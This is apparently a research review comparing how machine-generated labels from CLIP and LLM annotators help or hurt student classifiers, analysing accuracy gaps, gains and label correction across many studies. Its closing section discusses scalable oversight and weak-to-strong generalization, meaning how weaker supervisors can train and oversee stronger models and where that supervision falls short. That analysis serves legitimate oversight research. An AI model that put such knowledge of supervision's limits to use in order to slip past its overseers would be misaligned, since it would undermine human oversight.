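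On the chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP's errors did less harm than random ones. Most of the findings are rare, so random flips produce far more false positives than true ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a certain disease. Flipping 28.3 percent of the labels at random leaves about 14 of the 20 marked as diseased but also marks about 277 healthy patients as diseased, so 95 percent of the positive labels are wrong. BiomedCLIP's "abnormal" label is crude, but it is at least more common among people who have the disease. The reversal is better evidence that a 28 percent error rate is damaging for rare categories than that the annotator's mistakes are mild.

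Labels with random errors also did harm on two of the sets when there were 1,000 gold labels, although the theory that Xu and colleagues start from implies that labels with independent errors can only help. In the theory, a noisy label counts as a fraction of a gold one, but the training gave it full weight, so the 5,000 noisy labels together counted five times as much as the 1,000 gold ones.

### A rule for adding machine labels

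Xu and colleagues turned the crossover into a rule for when to add machine labels. An engineer trains a student on the gold labels and measures its AUC on held-out gold data. The engineer then estimates the AUC achievable with machine labels, either directly from the annotator or by training one student on very few gold labels and as many machine labels as possible. If the second AUC is higher, the engineer adds the machine labels.

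The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 39 of 42 combinations of dataset, network, annotator, gold labels and machine labels. The three misses were on skin images with 10 or 20 gold labels, where machine labels raised AUC by no more than 0.017. The rule was right in all 30 combinations where the effect was large enough to distinguish from chance.

This record is less impressive than it looks because, at the smallest number of gold labels, one of the students used to test the rule was also used to estimate how much machine labels can achieve. For example, the skin student with 10 gold labels rose from 0.555 to 0.584, and the estimate was 0.584, so the rule could not have been wrong about this student.

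The 42 combinations also leave out the tissue slides, where the annotator was much better. Across the 42, the estimated AUC for machine labels was always between about 0.56 and 0.62. An engineer who added machine labels whenever the starting AUC was below 0.6, without measuring the annotator, would have made nearly the same decisions. The check supports the sign version but doesn't show that measuring the annotator was necessary.

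The gap predicted the direction of the effect better than the size of the effect. On skin images with 1,000 gold labels, the gap was −0.271 for BiomedCLIP and −0.297 for a second annotator, PubMedCLIP. PubMedCLIP's labels lowered AUC by 0.232, almost twice BiomedCLIP's 0.122. With only 10 or 20 gold labels, the sampling error of the measured gap was also large enough that one of three repeats sometimes led to the opposite decision.

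In another test, Xu and colleagues reworded BiomedCLIP's prompt for the skin images and kept the student the same.

| Prompt | Annotator's AUC | Gain with 10 gold labels | Gain with 100 gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long clinical description | 0.671 | +0.098 | +0.120 |
| Original | 0.615 | +0.043 | +0.053 |
| Everyday wording | 0.543 | −0.032 | +0.020 |
| Two-word label | 0.539 | −0.047 | −0.054 |

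The gain followed the difference between the annotator's AUC and the student's starting AUC. Because the student was the same each time, the gain followed the annotator's AUC equally well. From the worst prompt to the best, the annotator's AUC rose by 0.132, and the student's final AUC rose by 0.145 with 10 gold labels and by 0.174 with 100. On the tissue slides, where the labels stayed the same and the student changed, a rise of 0.391 in the student's starting AUC raised its final AUC by only 0.028.

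Together, the two tests suggest that when machine labels greatly outnumber gold ones, the student's final accuracy is close to its annotator's, whatever its starting accuracy. The student's gain is then roughly the initial gap between the two, consistent with the gain version, while its final score depends mainly on label quality.

However, the prompt test conflicts with the main experiment. With the original prompt, 100 gold labels and 5,000 machine labels, AUC rose by 0.053 in one and fell by 0.051 in the other. The gaps reported for the prompt test imply a starting AUC of 0.531, but the main experiment started at 0.656. The ranking of the four prompts may still be right, but the prompt test doesn't reliably show whether each prompt raised or lowered AUC.

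A comparison of training methods has a similar problem. With 1,000 gold labels, a noise-robust method called co-teaching reached an AUC of 0.755 on the skin images, against 0.624 for ordinary training. But ordinary training reached 0.733 with the same numbers of labels in the main experiment, so co-teaching may add little. The student did better than all of these with gold labels alone, at 0.854.

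AUC also doesn't measure where the annotator draws the line between yes and no, which affects the labels. Everyday wording changed 88 percent of the skin labels, but the annotator's AUC fell only from 0.615 to 0.543. A model can even have a higher AUC than another but lower accuracy. If the scores for cancerous and healthy tissue follow bell curves of equal width, a student with 50 gold labels and an AUC of 0.832 could be right about 75 percent of the time. BiomedCLIP had a higher AUC but was right 72.8 percent of the time.

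### Adding LLM labels to text models

Kurniawan and colleagues trained four encoders to classify tweets, both on expert labels alone and on those labels plus a larger set from the text LLM Llama-3.3-70B, which was 90.25 percent accurate. They measured the classifiers' performance in accuracy.

| Encoder | Starting accuracy | Gap | Final accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRoBERTa | 92.05% | −1.8 | 92.50% | +0.45 |
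| SecureBERT-2.0 | 93.70% | −3.5 | 93.25% | −0.45 |
| CySecBERT | 94.10% | −3.9 | 92.10% | −2.0 |
| CTI-BERT | 94.45% | −4.2 | 91.55% | −2.9 |

All four encoders were already more accurate than the LLM. Adding its labels slightly raised the accuracy of the weakest encoder and lowered that of the other three, with larger losses for encoders that were further ahead of the LLM. The changes for SecRoBERTa and SecureBERT-2.0 are small enough to be due to chance. An experiment with four encoders and one annotator also can't show whether the accuracy gap predicts gain better than starting accuracy does.

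Hsu and Roberts (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision*, started with much weaker students. Their task was to find and classify phrases in clinical notes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on three gold-labelled notes and used it to label the rest of the training notes. They then trained PubMedBERT, an encoder pretrained on biomedical text, first on those labels and then on the three gold notes. The starting score comes from a PubMedBERT trained on the three gold notes alone. All scores are F1.

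| Phrases to find | Annotator | Start | Gap | Final | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | 60.5 | 27.5 | +32.9 | 75.4 | +47.9 |
| Personal details | 59.0 | 30.8 | +28.2 | 63.4 | +32.5 |
| Clinical events | 74.2 | 59.5 | +14.7 | 77.7 | +18.1 |
| Medications and side effects | 62.5 | 65.6 | −3.0 | 77.5 | +11.9 |

In the table, tasks with a larger gap between the annotator and the starting model gained more. Clinical events had the best labels but only the third-largest gain. The gap therefore predicts the order of the gains better than label quality does. But starting F1 alone predicts the same order, so the table doesn't show that including the annotator's score improves the prediction.

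The last row goes against the sign version. The annotator scored 3 points below the student, but the student still gained 11.9 points. With only three gold notes, PubMedBERT had seen very few examples of each kind of phrase, so even imperfect labels on hundreds more notes helped. With 10 gold notes, the gains shrank to between 4.7 and 16.8 points. With 50, the student lost 1.3 points on dates and times. Losses may have stayed small because the student trained on the gold notes last, which could correct some of what it had learned from the LLM.

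In *AFaCTA*, Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) found the same decline with a classifier that sorted sentences from political speeches by whether they contain a checkable fact. GPT-4 judged each sentence in three different ways. It was right 98.5 percent of the time when all three judgments agreed, and 74.6 percent when they didn't. Labels from unanimous judgments helped the classifier more when it had 500 gold sentences than when it had nearly 2,000, and they helped more than labels from split judgments.

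### Correcting the labels before mixing them in

Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues (2026), in *khammoon*, report a case in which the student was far ahead of its annotator and the damage was small. Thai is written without spaces, and they wanted a program that splits it into its smallest meaningful units. The LLM Qwen3-30B labelled about 70 million characters of text. Of the boundaries it marked, 97.7 percent were correct, and it found 96.9 percent of the true boundaries, for an F1 of about 0.973.

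The student was a small network with about a million weights and no general pretraining. It trained first on the LLM's labels and then on 1,484 sentences labelled by people, either alone or in an equal mixture with LLM labels.

| LLM labels | F1 before second stage | Human labels only | Equal mixture | Cost of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.9772 | 0.9971 | 0.9928 | 0.0043 |
| After one round of correction | 0.9916 | 0.9970 | 0.9957 | 0.0013 |
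| After two rounds | 0.9955 | 0.9974 | 0.9972 | 0.0002 |

Mixing in the uncorrected labels lowered F1 by 0.0043, as the sign version predicts for a student about 0.024 ahead of its annotator. Many of the LLM's mistakes were systematic. It missed 2,859 boundaries inside Thai text, and 20 common strings, including the words for "community" and "law", accounted for 39 percent of these misses. On a separate test set, a student trained only on the uncorrected labels had an F1 of 0.962, the same as the LLM's.

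The first round of correction replaced the LLM's segmentation of recurring strings with the human annotators' segmentation. In the second, a model fine-tuned on the human labels re-segmented the Thai text. The two rounds nearly eliminated the drop in score from mixing machine labels with human ones. The remaining drop of 0.0002 amounts to a dozen or so errors among roughly 35,000 boundaries. Better labels and a smaller accuracy gap explain the improvement equally well, because the student's score with human labels alone hardly changed.

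Sirichotedumrong and colleagues still chose the mixture for the version they released. The human-labelled training sentences never mention COVID-19 and always split words at hyphens, so a student fine-tuned on them alone began to split "COVID-19" into three pieces. Adding the LLM labels kept patterns like the unsplit "COVID-19" in the training data. The F1 scores in the table barely reflect this benefit, because the test sentences come from the same source as the human-labelled training sentences.

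## Text classifiers trained on LLM labels: annotator, starting and final accuracy compared

BiomedCLIP's labels helped weak students and harmed strong ones, but those students were image classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a study of text models that compares the accuracy gap with label accuracy across many datasets and annotators, so the evidence here comes from studies with other aims, most of them from before 2025.

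### Scores from six studies

In one of the two recent studies, *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith trained the encoder RoBERTa on labels from two sizes of the open-weight LLM Qwen2.5. In the other, Kurniawan and colleagues trained encoders on Llama's labels for cyber-threat tweets.

The other four studies used annotators that newer models have long since surpassed. Pangakis and Wolken used GPT-4 as the annotator for 14 social-science tasks. In *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Flan-T5, to list what a product can be used for according to a customer's review. In *Zero-shot Slot Filling in the Age of LLMs for Dialogue Systems*, Rana, Hacioglu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to extract details such as the reason for a call from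 customer-service transcripts. In *Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Semi-Supervised Sequence Generation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base on ChatGPT's labels to parse sentences, which means marking their nested phrases, and to pick out the details in flight requests and voice commands.

All scores in the table are out of 100. Most are F1. The product-use score compares lists of phrases by meaning.

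| Task and annotator | Year | Measure | Annotator | Start | Final | Gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop products, Qwen2.5 3B | 2025 | Accuracy | | | 66.1 | | |
| Shop products, Qwen2.5 7B | 2025 | Accuracy | | | 92.7 | | |
| Cyber-threat tweets, Llama-3.3-70B | 2026 | Accuracy | 90.3 | | 90.7–91.8 | | |
| 14 social-science tasks (mean, BERT), GPT-4 | 2024 | F1 | 55.2 | 41.1 | 53.2 | +14.1 | +12.1 |
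| Product uses, GPT-4 | 2024 | Similarity | 70.4 | 2.3 | 61.8 | +68.1 | +59.5 |
| Product uses, GPT-3.5 | 2024 | Similarity | 65.6 | 2.3 | 54.1 | +63.3 | +51.8 |
| Service calls, a commercial LLM | 2024 | F1 | | 52 | 77 | | +25 |
| News parsing, 50 gold labels, ChatGPT | 2023 | F1 | 69.1 | 0 | 71.6 | +69.1 | +71.6 |
| News parsing, 250 gold labels, ChatGPT | 2023 | F1 | 70.7 | 59.7 | 74.7 | +11.0 | +15.0 |
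| Biomedical parsing, 50 gold labels, ChatGPT | 2023 | F1 | 60.0 | 0 | 63.8 | +60.0 | +63.8 |
| Biomedical parsing, 250 gold labels, ChatGPT | 2023 | F1 | 59.9 | 54.1 | 63.7 | +5.8 | +9.6 |
| Flight requests, 50 gold labels, ChatGPT | 2023 | F1 | 84.6 | 34.1 | 89.5 | +50.5 | +55.4 |
| Voice commands, 50 gold labels, ChatGPT | 2023 | F1 | 87.9 | 30.6 | 89.3 | +57.3 | +58.7 |

The recent studies report the fewest of the three accuracies. Their students were encoders with new classification heads, which start near chance, so these studies can't distinguish the effect of label accuracy from that of the accuracy gap between annotator and student.

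The starting scores were also measured in different ways. Kohlenberg and Rana measured theirs by prompting the student before training. The starting scores for the social-science and ChatGPT rows come from a separate copy of the student, trained on 50 or 250 human labels. The final student started again from the pretrained weights and trained only on the LLM's labels. The gain in those rows is what an engineer would get by replacing the first classifier with the second.

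In the six ChatGPT rows, ranking the tasks by gap gives exactly the order of the gains. Ranking them by ChatGPT's own score gives almost exactly the order of the final scores. Both patterns follow from a simple identity:

gain − gap = final accuracy − label accuracy

Students in the complete rows finished between 12 points below their annotator and 5 points above it, while the gaps between annotator and starting accuracy ranged from 6 to 69 points. Each student's gain therefore differed from its gap by at most 12 points, so larger gaps generally came with larger gains.

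The clearest example is biomedical parsing, where ChatGPT scored 60 whether its prompt examples came from 50 or 250 gold-labelled sentences, and the final student scored 64 both times. The starting score was 0 in one case and 54 in the other, so the gain was 64 points or 10. The larger gap between annotator and starting model therefore came with the larger gain, but the design guaranteed this because the final student was trained independently of the starting one. A larger gap did not lead to higher final accuracy on news parsing, where the student with a gap of 69 points finished 3 points below the one with a gap of 11.

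### A placebo test on 14 tasks

The 14 tasks in Pangakis and Wolken allow a better test. Each is a yes-or-no question from a published study, such as whether a tweet criticises a scientific paper or whether a headline mentions religion. Pangakis and Wolken trained BERT separately on 250 human labels, 1,000 human labels and 1,000 GPT-4 labels, and published the F1 scores for every task.

Compared with the starting student, BERT trained on 250 human labels, GPT-4 scored higher on nine tasks, lower on four and the same on one. Whether GPT-4 scored higher or lower correctly predicts the direction of the change in BERT's F1 on 10 of the 13 tasks where their scores differed. But on 10 of the 14 tasks, BERT's F1 changed by no more than 0.04, which could easily be chance.

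Correlations across the 14 tasks, calculated from the published scores, appear to strongly support the gain version. The first column shows these correlations, and the second shows the equivalent ones for the student trained on 1,000 human labels.

| Predictor | Correlation with gain from GPT-4's labels | Correlation with gain from human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between GPT-4 and the starting student | 0.95 | 0.94 |
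| GPT-4's F1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Starting F1 | −0.60 | −0.62 |

The second column serves as a control because GPT-4 labelled none of the data behind it, yet the gap to GPT-4 predicts those gains almost as well. GPT-4's score must therefore reflect something else, most likely how high any well-trained classifier can score on the task. Clear categories make a task easier both for GPT-4 and for a BERT trained on 1,000 labels, whether or not GPT-4 produced them.

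Predicting final accuracy from label accuracy and starting accuracy avoids having starting accuracy in both the gap and the gain, but it doesn't solve this problem. Each extra point of F1 for GPT-4 is associated with 1.02 extra points for the student trained on GPT-4's labels and 1.01 for the student trained on human labels. The starting score adds almost nothing to either prediction.

Three tasks produce much of the pattern. They involve detecting whether a headline or social-media post mentions gender, race or religion, and BERT scored at most 0.21 on them with 250 human labels. Across the other 11 tasks, the gap and the starting score predict the gain equally well, with correlations of about 0.6 in absolute value. GPT-4's score and the starting score also correlate at 0.95 across these 11 tasks, which leaves hardly any independent variation for estimating their separate effects.

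The choice of measure can reverse the sign of the gap. Few of the texts mention race, so a BERT model that never detected a mention was still right 97 percent of the time. GPT-4 was right 96 percent of the time, a gap of −1 point in accuracy, but the gap in F1 was +57 points. An engineer who measured only accuracy would have rejected GPT-4's labels, although training on them gave BERT a fairly good F1 of 0.64.

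### How task difficulty hides the value of accurate labels

In the table of correlations, GPT-4's F1 is almost uncorrelated with the gain, but accurate labels may still be useful. Here are two invented tasks with two annotators each.

| Task | Label accuracy | Starting accuracy | Final accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, annotator 1 | 92 | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Easy, annotator 2 | 96 | 90 | 96 | 6 |
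| Hard, annotator 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Hard, annotator 2 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 30 |

Within each task, one more point of label accuracy adds one point of gain. Across all four rows, however, the correlation between label accuracy and gain is −0.82, so pooling such tasks would make it look as if worse labels help more. The correlation is negative because the labels are accurate on the easy task, where the student has little room to improve, and poor on the hard task, where it has plenty.

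Differences in task difficulty can make final accuracy appear to depend more on label quality than it does. GPT-4's F1 correlates at 0.95 with the final F1 of students trained on its labels, but it also correlates at 0.94 with the F1 of students trained on 1,000 human labels. The first correlation therefore doesn't show that label quality decides the outcome, because tasks that are hard for GPT-4 also tend to be hard for students that never saw its labels.

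Measured label accuracy also varies between datasets for reasons unrelated to the student. Using the same prompt, Kurniawan and colleagues' annotator correctly labeled 90 percent of their own tweets but only 75 percent of those in an older collection. They suspect that the older collection counts as threats some vaguer tweets that their prompt told the LLM to reject. Wrong gold labels also affect measured accuracy. In the factual-consistency data that Nahum and colleagues checked, the LLMs' F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83 after experts corrected the gold labels.

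### Different labels for the same task

Comparing annotators on a single task removes differences in task difficulty. In Kohlenberg and colleagues' product-review study, GPT-4 scored 4.8 points higher than GPT-3.5, and the student trained on its labels finished 7.7 points higher. Two parsing studies trained T5-Base students with different annotators. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (Zhao, 2023) used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Codex's parses were 2 to 6 points better than ChatGPT's, and its students also finished about 2 to 6 points higher.

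Better labels clearly go with better students here, but the starting score is the same or nearly the same for both annotators, so these comparisons can't show whether label accuracy or the gap between annotator and starting accuracy is the better predictor.

They do show that neither predictor is enough. Lu and Smith tried two ways of choosing which of Qwen2.5 7B's labels to replace with gold ones. In the first, they replaced the labels with the least certainty, judging by the probabilities the LLM gave each category. In the second, they prompted the LLM several times with different examples and replaced the labels that changed.

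| Task | Qwen2.5 7B's labels | Least certain labels replaced | Changing labels replaced | All gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Shop products | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| Party manifestos | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Offensive tweets | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

Replacing an LLM's label with the gold one can't lower label accuracy, but the first method didn't improve RoBERTa on three of the four tasks. The second closed most of the accuracy gap with training on gold labels. It may have replaced more labels, and it may also have been better at finding the wrong ones, since an LLM can be confident in a wrong label.

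Some of the differences between columns are probably chance. On the offensive tweets, RoBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points across runs when it was trained on the 7B model's labels, compared with 0.2 points for gold labels. On the manifestos, only 30 percent of test texts got the same answer in all five runs, compared with 82 percent for gold labels. The accuracy of a single student trained on LLM labels could easily be several points above or below the average, so one measured gain is weak evidence for any version of the claim.

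The number of labels matters too. Kurniawan and colleagues trained each encoder on a random 1,497 of Llama's labels and then on all 11,451. Label accuracy and the gap were essentially the same, but F1 was 0.7 to 2.2 points higher with the larger set. With 1,497 labels from each source, the encoders trained on human labels scored about 3 F1 points higher than those trained on Llama's. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text three times and dropped the texts on which its answers varied, about a fifth of the training set. The remaining labels were considerably more accurate, but BERT's average F1 fell by 0.004. The smaller training set may have offset the benefit of more accurate labels, or the filtering may have mostly removed erratic errors that BERT was already averaging out.

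Human labels don't always train a better student than LLM labels. On the product reviews, a student trained on labels from seven experts scored 59.8 and one trained on GPT-4's labels scored 61.8, a difference that could be chance. The experts each labelled a different part of the data and often disagreed, with an average agreement score of 0.51 on a shared set of 100 reviews. GPT-4 scored 0.97 when compared with its own repeated answers. This consistency makes a labelling rule easier to learn, whether or not the rule is right. Students trained on labels from two commercial labelling firms scored only 29.6 and 17.9.

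Rana and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B reached an F1 of 74 when trained on human labels, 77 on LLM labels and 78 on both. In 20 transcripts they checked, the human annotators had missed about eight details per call and the LLM four. The human annotators were good at marking names but often overlooked details that nobody states outright, such as the reason for the call.

Training on the LLM's labels raised Llama's F1 by 14 points on two of the three test sets, although it started at 47 on one and 78 on the other. Starting accuracy alone would not have predicted equal gains. On the third set, calls about finance, which the training data didn't cover, F1 rose from 31 to 78.

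### The same annotator where the student is weak and where it is strong

*Large Language Models as Annotators* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) is the closest thing to a direct test on text. Its student predicted whether two questions on Quora mean the same thing. The student began as a small encoder already trained for web search, so it could score the similarity of two questions without further training.

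Bansal and Sharma compared this base model's scores with the gold labels and set aside the 60 percent of question pairs on which it did best or worst. They fine-tuned the student on gold labels for the other 40 percent. GPT-3.5 then labelled some or all of the set-aside pairs, and they retrained the student with those labels added. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100.

| Test pairs | Start | All set-aside pairs labelled | 10%, where the base model was most wrong | 10%, where it was most right |
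|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.8 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 86.8 |
| Base model most wrong | 59.3 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 60.0 |
| Base model most right | 99.1 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.8 |

With all the set-aside pairs labelled, the student gained 6.5 points where it had been weak and lost 0.9 where it had been nearly perfect. The sign version predicts this pattern, which here appears within a single student. Labelling a tenth of the data, chosen where the base model was most wrong, helped more than labelling all the set-aside pairs. The extra labels mostly covered pairs the student already handled well, where GPT-3.5's mistakes could only do harm.

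The experiment is a limited test of the gap's effect. Bansal and Sharma don't tabulate GPT-3.5's score for the two groups, though they report that its accuracy didn't depend on how far fine-tuning had moved the student's score for a pair. A student that already scores 99.1 also has little room to improve, whatever the labels.

Choosing pairs this way requires gold labels, so Bansal and Sharma also tested a substitute, which picks the pairs where the fine-tuned student's score differs most from the base model's, on the theory that fine-tuning moves the score most where the base model was wrong. In a second experiment with gold labels for a random tenth of the data, GPT-3.5's labels for these pairs raised AUC from 85.8 to 86.4, compared with 86.0 for randomly chosen pairs.

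Results were less clear on a search task, where the student had to recommend products that customers also buy. The score is the share of searches whose top result is relevant.

| Domain | Base model | After fine-tuning on other domains | After adding GPT-3.5's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages about the US | 12.3% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Books | 16.8% | 17.4% | 18.3% |
| Kitchen products | 32.9% | 31.5% | 32.9% |

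The first row comes from a similar task, recommending related Wikipedia pages. GPT-3.5 was clearly better than the student on Wikipedia pages and books, but no better on kitchen products. As the gap predicts, the student ended up no better than the base model on kitchen products. But measured from just before it received GPT-3.5's labels, the student gained more on kitchen products than on the other two, because the labels repaired damage from earlier fine-tuning on other products. Whether the kitchen result supports the gap as a predictor therefore depends on which of these two models an engineer takes as the starting point.

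### Small students that outperform their annotator

T5-Base has only 220 million weights, but it scored 1 to 5 points higher than ChatGPT in all six rows of the first table. ChatGPT's prompt included at most 30 examples of each task, and parsing data is unlike the ordinary text that LLMs are trained on. ChatGPT could still generate thousands of labels, though their quality was mediocre.

To investigate how the student improved on its labels, Zhao and colleagues trained it on ChatGPT's parses of 4,000 news sentences until it reproduced them almost perfectly, with an F1 of about 97. Its score on other sentences kept rising even as it learned the wrong labels. The student nearly matched ChatGPT on the half of those other sentences that ChatGPT parsed best, and did better than ChatGPT on the half it parsed worst.

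Zhao and colleagues then removed 200 sentences from the training data and trained a new student. ChatGPT had parsed 100 of these almost correctly, with an average F1 of 96, and the other 100 badly, averaging 32. The new student's parses agreed closely with ChatGPT's good ones but not with its bad ones. They conclude that the student learns good labels as part of a general pattern and memorises bad ones individually, so the errors in the bad ones don't carry over to new sentences.

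This matches the definition of random errors, since the student couldn't predict the bad parses from the other labels. But the badly parsed sentences may also have been harder. A student might disagree with any parse of a difficult sentence, including a correct one, so the test doesn't prove that ChatGPT's errors had no pattern.

Zhao's study with Codex tracked the student model during training and found that the student fitted the more accurate labels first. Partway through training, the student's own answers were often better than the labels it had fitted least well. Training to the end then forces it to replace some of those answers with worse labels.

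Both studies use this to clean the labels. In one, Zhao keeps the labels that the student fits best, trains a second student on them, and has it relabel the rest. With 50 gold labels for biomedical sentences, Codex scored 62.3, an ordinary student 65.6 and a student trained on the cleaned labels 69.0. In the other, Zhao and colleagues split the data in half, train a student on each half, and have each relabel the other half, because a student relabelling its own half would mostly repeat the labels it had memorised. After two rounds of relabelling, the final student scored 67.5 on the biomedical sentences, compared with 60.0 for ChatGPT. T5-Base needed about 500 human-labelled sentences to do as well.

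These results count against the version of the claim based on the gap's sign. If a parser already scored 62 on the biomedical sentences, its gap to ChatGPT would be −2 points, but retraining T5-Base from its pretrained weights on ChatGPT's labels would produce a better parser.

Students don't always do this well. Kohlenberg and colleagues' students finished 9 and 12 points below their annotators, and BERT scored higher than GPT-4 on only 4 of the 14 social-science tasks. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since those students trained on 1,000 to 2,000 labelled texts, while T5-Base had over 4,000 flight requests, about 10,000 biomedical sentences and 20,000 news sentences. On news sentences, T5-Base overtook ChatGPT once it had about 2,000 labels.

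The type of error probably matters as well. On the social-science tasks, GPT-4 tended to mark too many texts as positive. At the median, it found 80 percent of the true cases, but only 51 percent of the texts it marked were true cases. BERT trained on GPT-4's labels learned the same tendency. It found 74 percent of the true cases, and 50 percent of the texts it marked were true cases. BERT trained on 1,000 human labels found only 54 percent, but 71 percent of the texts it marked were true cases.

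## Weak supervisors and stronger learners

The small students that overtook ChatGPT on parsing started far behind it, but in AI oversight the student may already be ahead of its supervisor when training begins. Developers steer chatbots partly by training them on people's judgments of which answers are better, which works only while people can tell. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for safety. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the wider problem scalable oversight, meaning how to reward the intended behaviour correctly even when people can't efficiently judge it.

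If people or weaker AI systems label data for a model that is better than they are at the task, the gap is negative. If the sign of the gap determines whether training helps or hurts, their labels would make the model worse.

### GPT-4 trained on a much smaller model's labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a small language model, known as the weak supervisor. The experiment has three steps.

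1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest had taken about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues summarise each result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

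PGR = (final accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

With a supervisor accuracy of 60 percent, a student accuracy of 75 percent and a ceiling of 90 percent, PGR is 50 percent. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The tests covered 22 yes-or-no language tasks, chess puzzles where the model must find the best move, and reward modelling (predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer).

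| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Extra weight on the student's own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs closer in size | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies |

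Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The extra weight on confident answers made the largest difference. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 percent, although it slightly reduced small students' performance.

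The students still copied some mistakes, often agreeing with their supervisors on noticeably more items than the supervisors got right. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have added 15 points to PGR, but finding that point requires gold labels. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

### Starting accuracy is missing from the formula

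PGR compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, so it can't show whether the student improved. With the supervisor's accuracy standing in for label accuracy, rearranging the formula gives

gain = gap + PGR × (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

In the example above, the last term is 15 points. A student that started at 65 percent would gain 10 points, and one that started at 85 percent would lose 10. PGR is 50 percent in both cases.

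The right starting accuracy for GPT-4 is not obvious, because a model that has only learned to continue text needs a prompt before it will answer a question. Burns and colleagues prompted models on seven of the language tasks. Most did poorly, but on many tasks the largest models, given five gold-labelled examples in the prompt, were about as accurate as after fine-tuning on gold labels. Fine-tuning on a GPT-2-level model's labels typically left GPT-4 about halfway to that accuracy, so on those tasks the weak labels probably made GPT-4 less accurate than it was when prompted.

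An overseer with no gold labels could still put weak labels in the prompt. For the largest students, this worked about as well as or better than ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with extra weight on confident answers generally beat both. Burns and colleagues caution that similar questions may have appeared in the pretraining text, which could make prompting look more useful than it would be on tasks that people can't do.

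A weak supervisor can also start ahead of its student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments with open-weight models, including their starting accuracy. The experiments paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion weights with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the same language tasks. The students averaged 75.1 percent before training and the supervisors 79.2, because the supervisors had already learned the tasks from gold labels. After training on the supervisors' labels, the students averaged 82.5 percent, against a ceiling of 86.3.

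The average gap was therefore +4.1 points and the average gain was +7.4 points. Both are positive, as the sign version predicts. PGR calculated from these averages is 46 percent, similar to GPT-4's. "Weak" and "strong" refer to model size here, so a weak-to-strong generalization study isn't necessarily evidence about negative gaps.

### Gains from labels far less accurate than the student

Uzunoğlu and colleagues provide that evidence. Their supervisors were the smallest models in two open families, and their students were larger models that had only been pretrained. The table shows averages across five multiple-choice tests, mostly on science. The gap is based on the supervisor's accuracy on the test questions, which may differ somewhat from the accuracy of its training labels.

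| Supervisor | Student | Start | Gap | Gain, random sample of weak labels | Gain, filtered weak labels | Gain, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | −22.0 | +4.2 | +8.6 | +8.7 |
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | −30.7 | +0.9 | +7.1 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | −16.5 | +4.9 | +5.9 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | −19.4 | +6.5 | +8.0 | +8.6 |
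| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | −24.7 | +6.5 | +7.6 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | −26.8 | +6.6 | +7.7 | +7.6 |

All six students improved after training on a random sample of the weak labels, although their supervisors were 16 to 31 points less accurate than the students. Laya's improvement on labels with 40 percent random errors had already contradicted the sign version, but researchers had planted those errors, whereas the errors here came from real language models.

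The results don't fit the gain version well either. The four Qwen3 students had the same supervisor, and the one with the smallest deficit gained the least. Only the two OLMo2 students follow the order the gap predicts.

This is probably partly because the students knew many of the answers but had not learned to give them in the form the tests require. Even gold labels raised their accuracy by only 6 to 9 points. Students can learn the form of an answer from labels that are right half the time, and some of the errors may average out.

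The OLMo2-13B row also shows that PGR can be high when the student improves very little. The figures in the table give a PGR of 83 percent with the random sample, but the student gained less than a point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the gain as a share of the gain from gold labels. Here that share is 12 percent.

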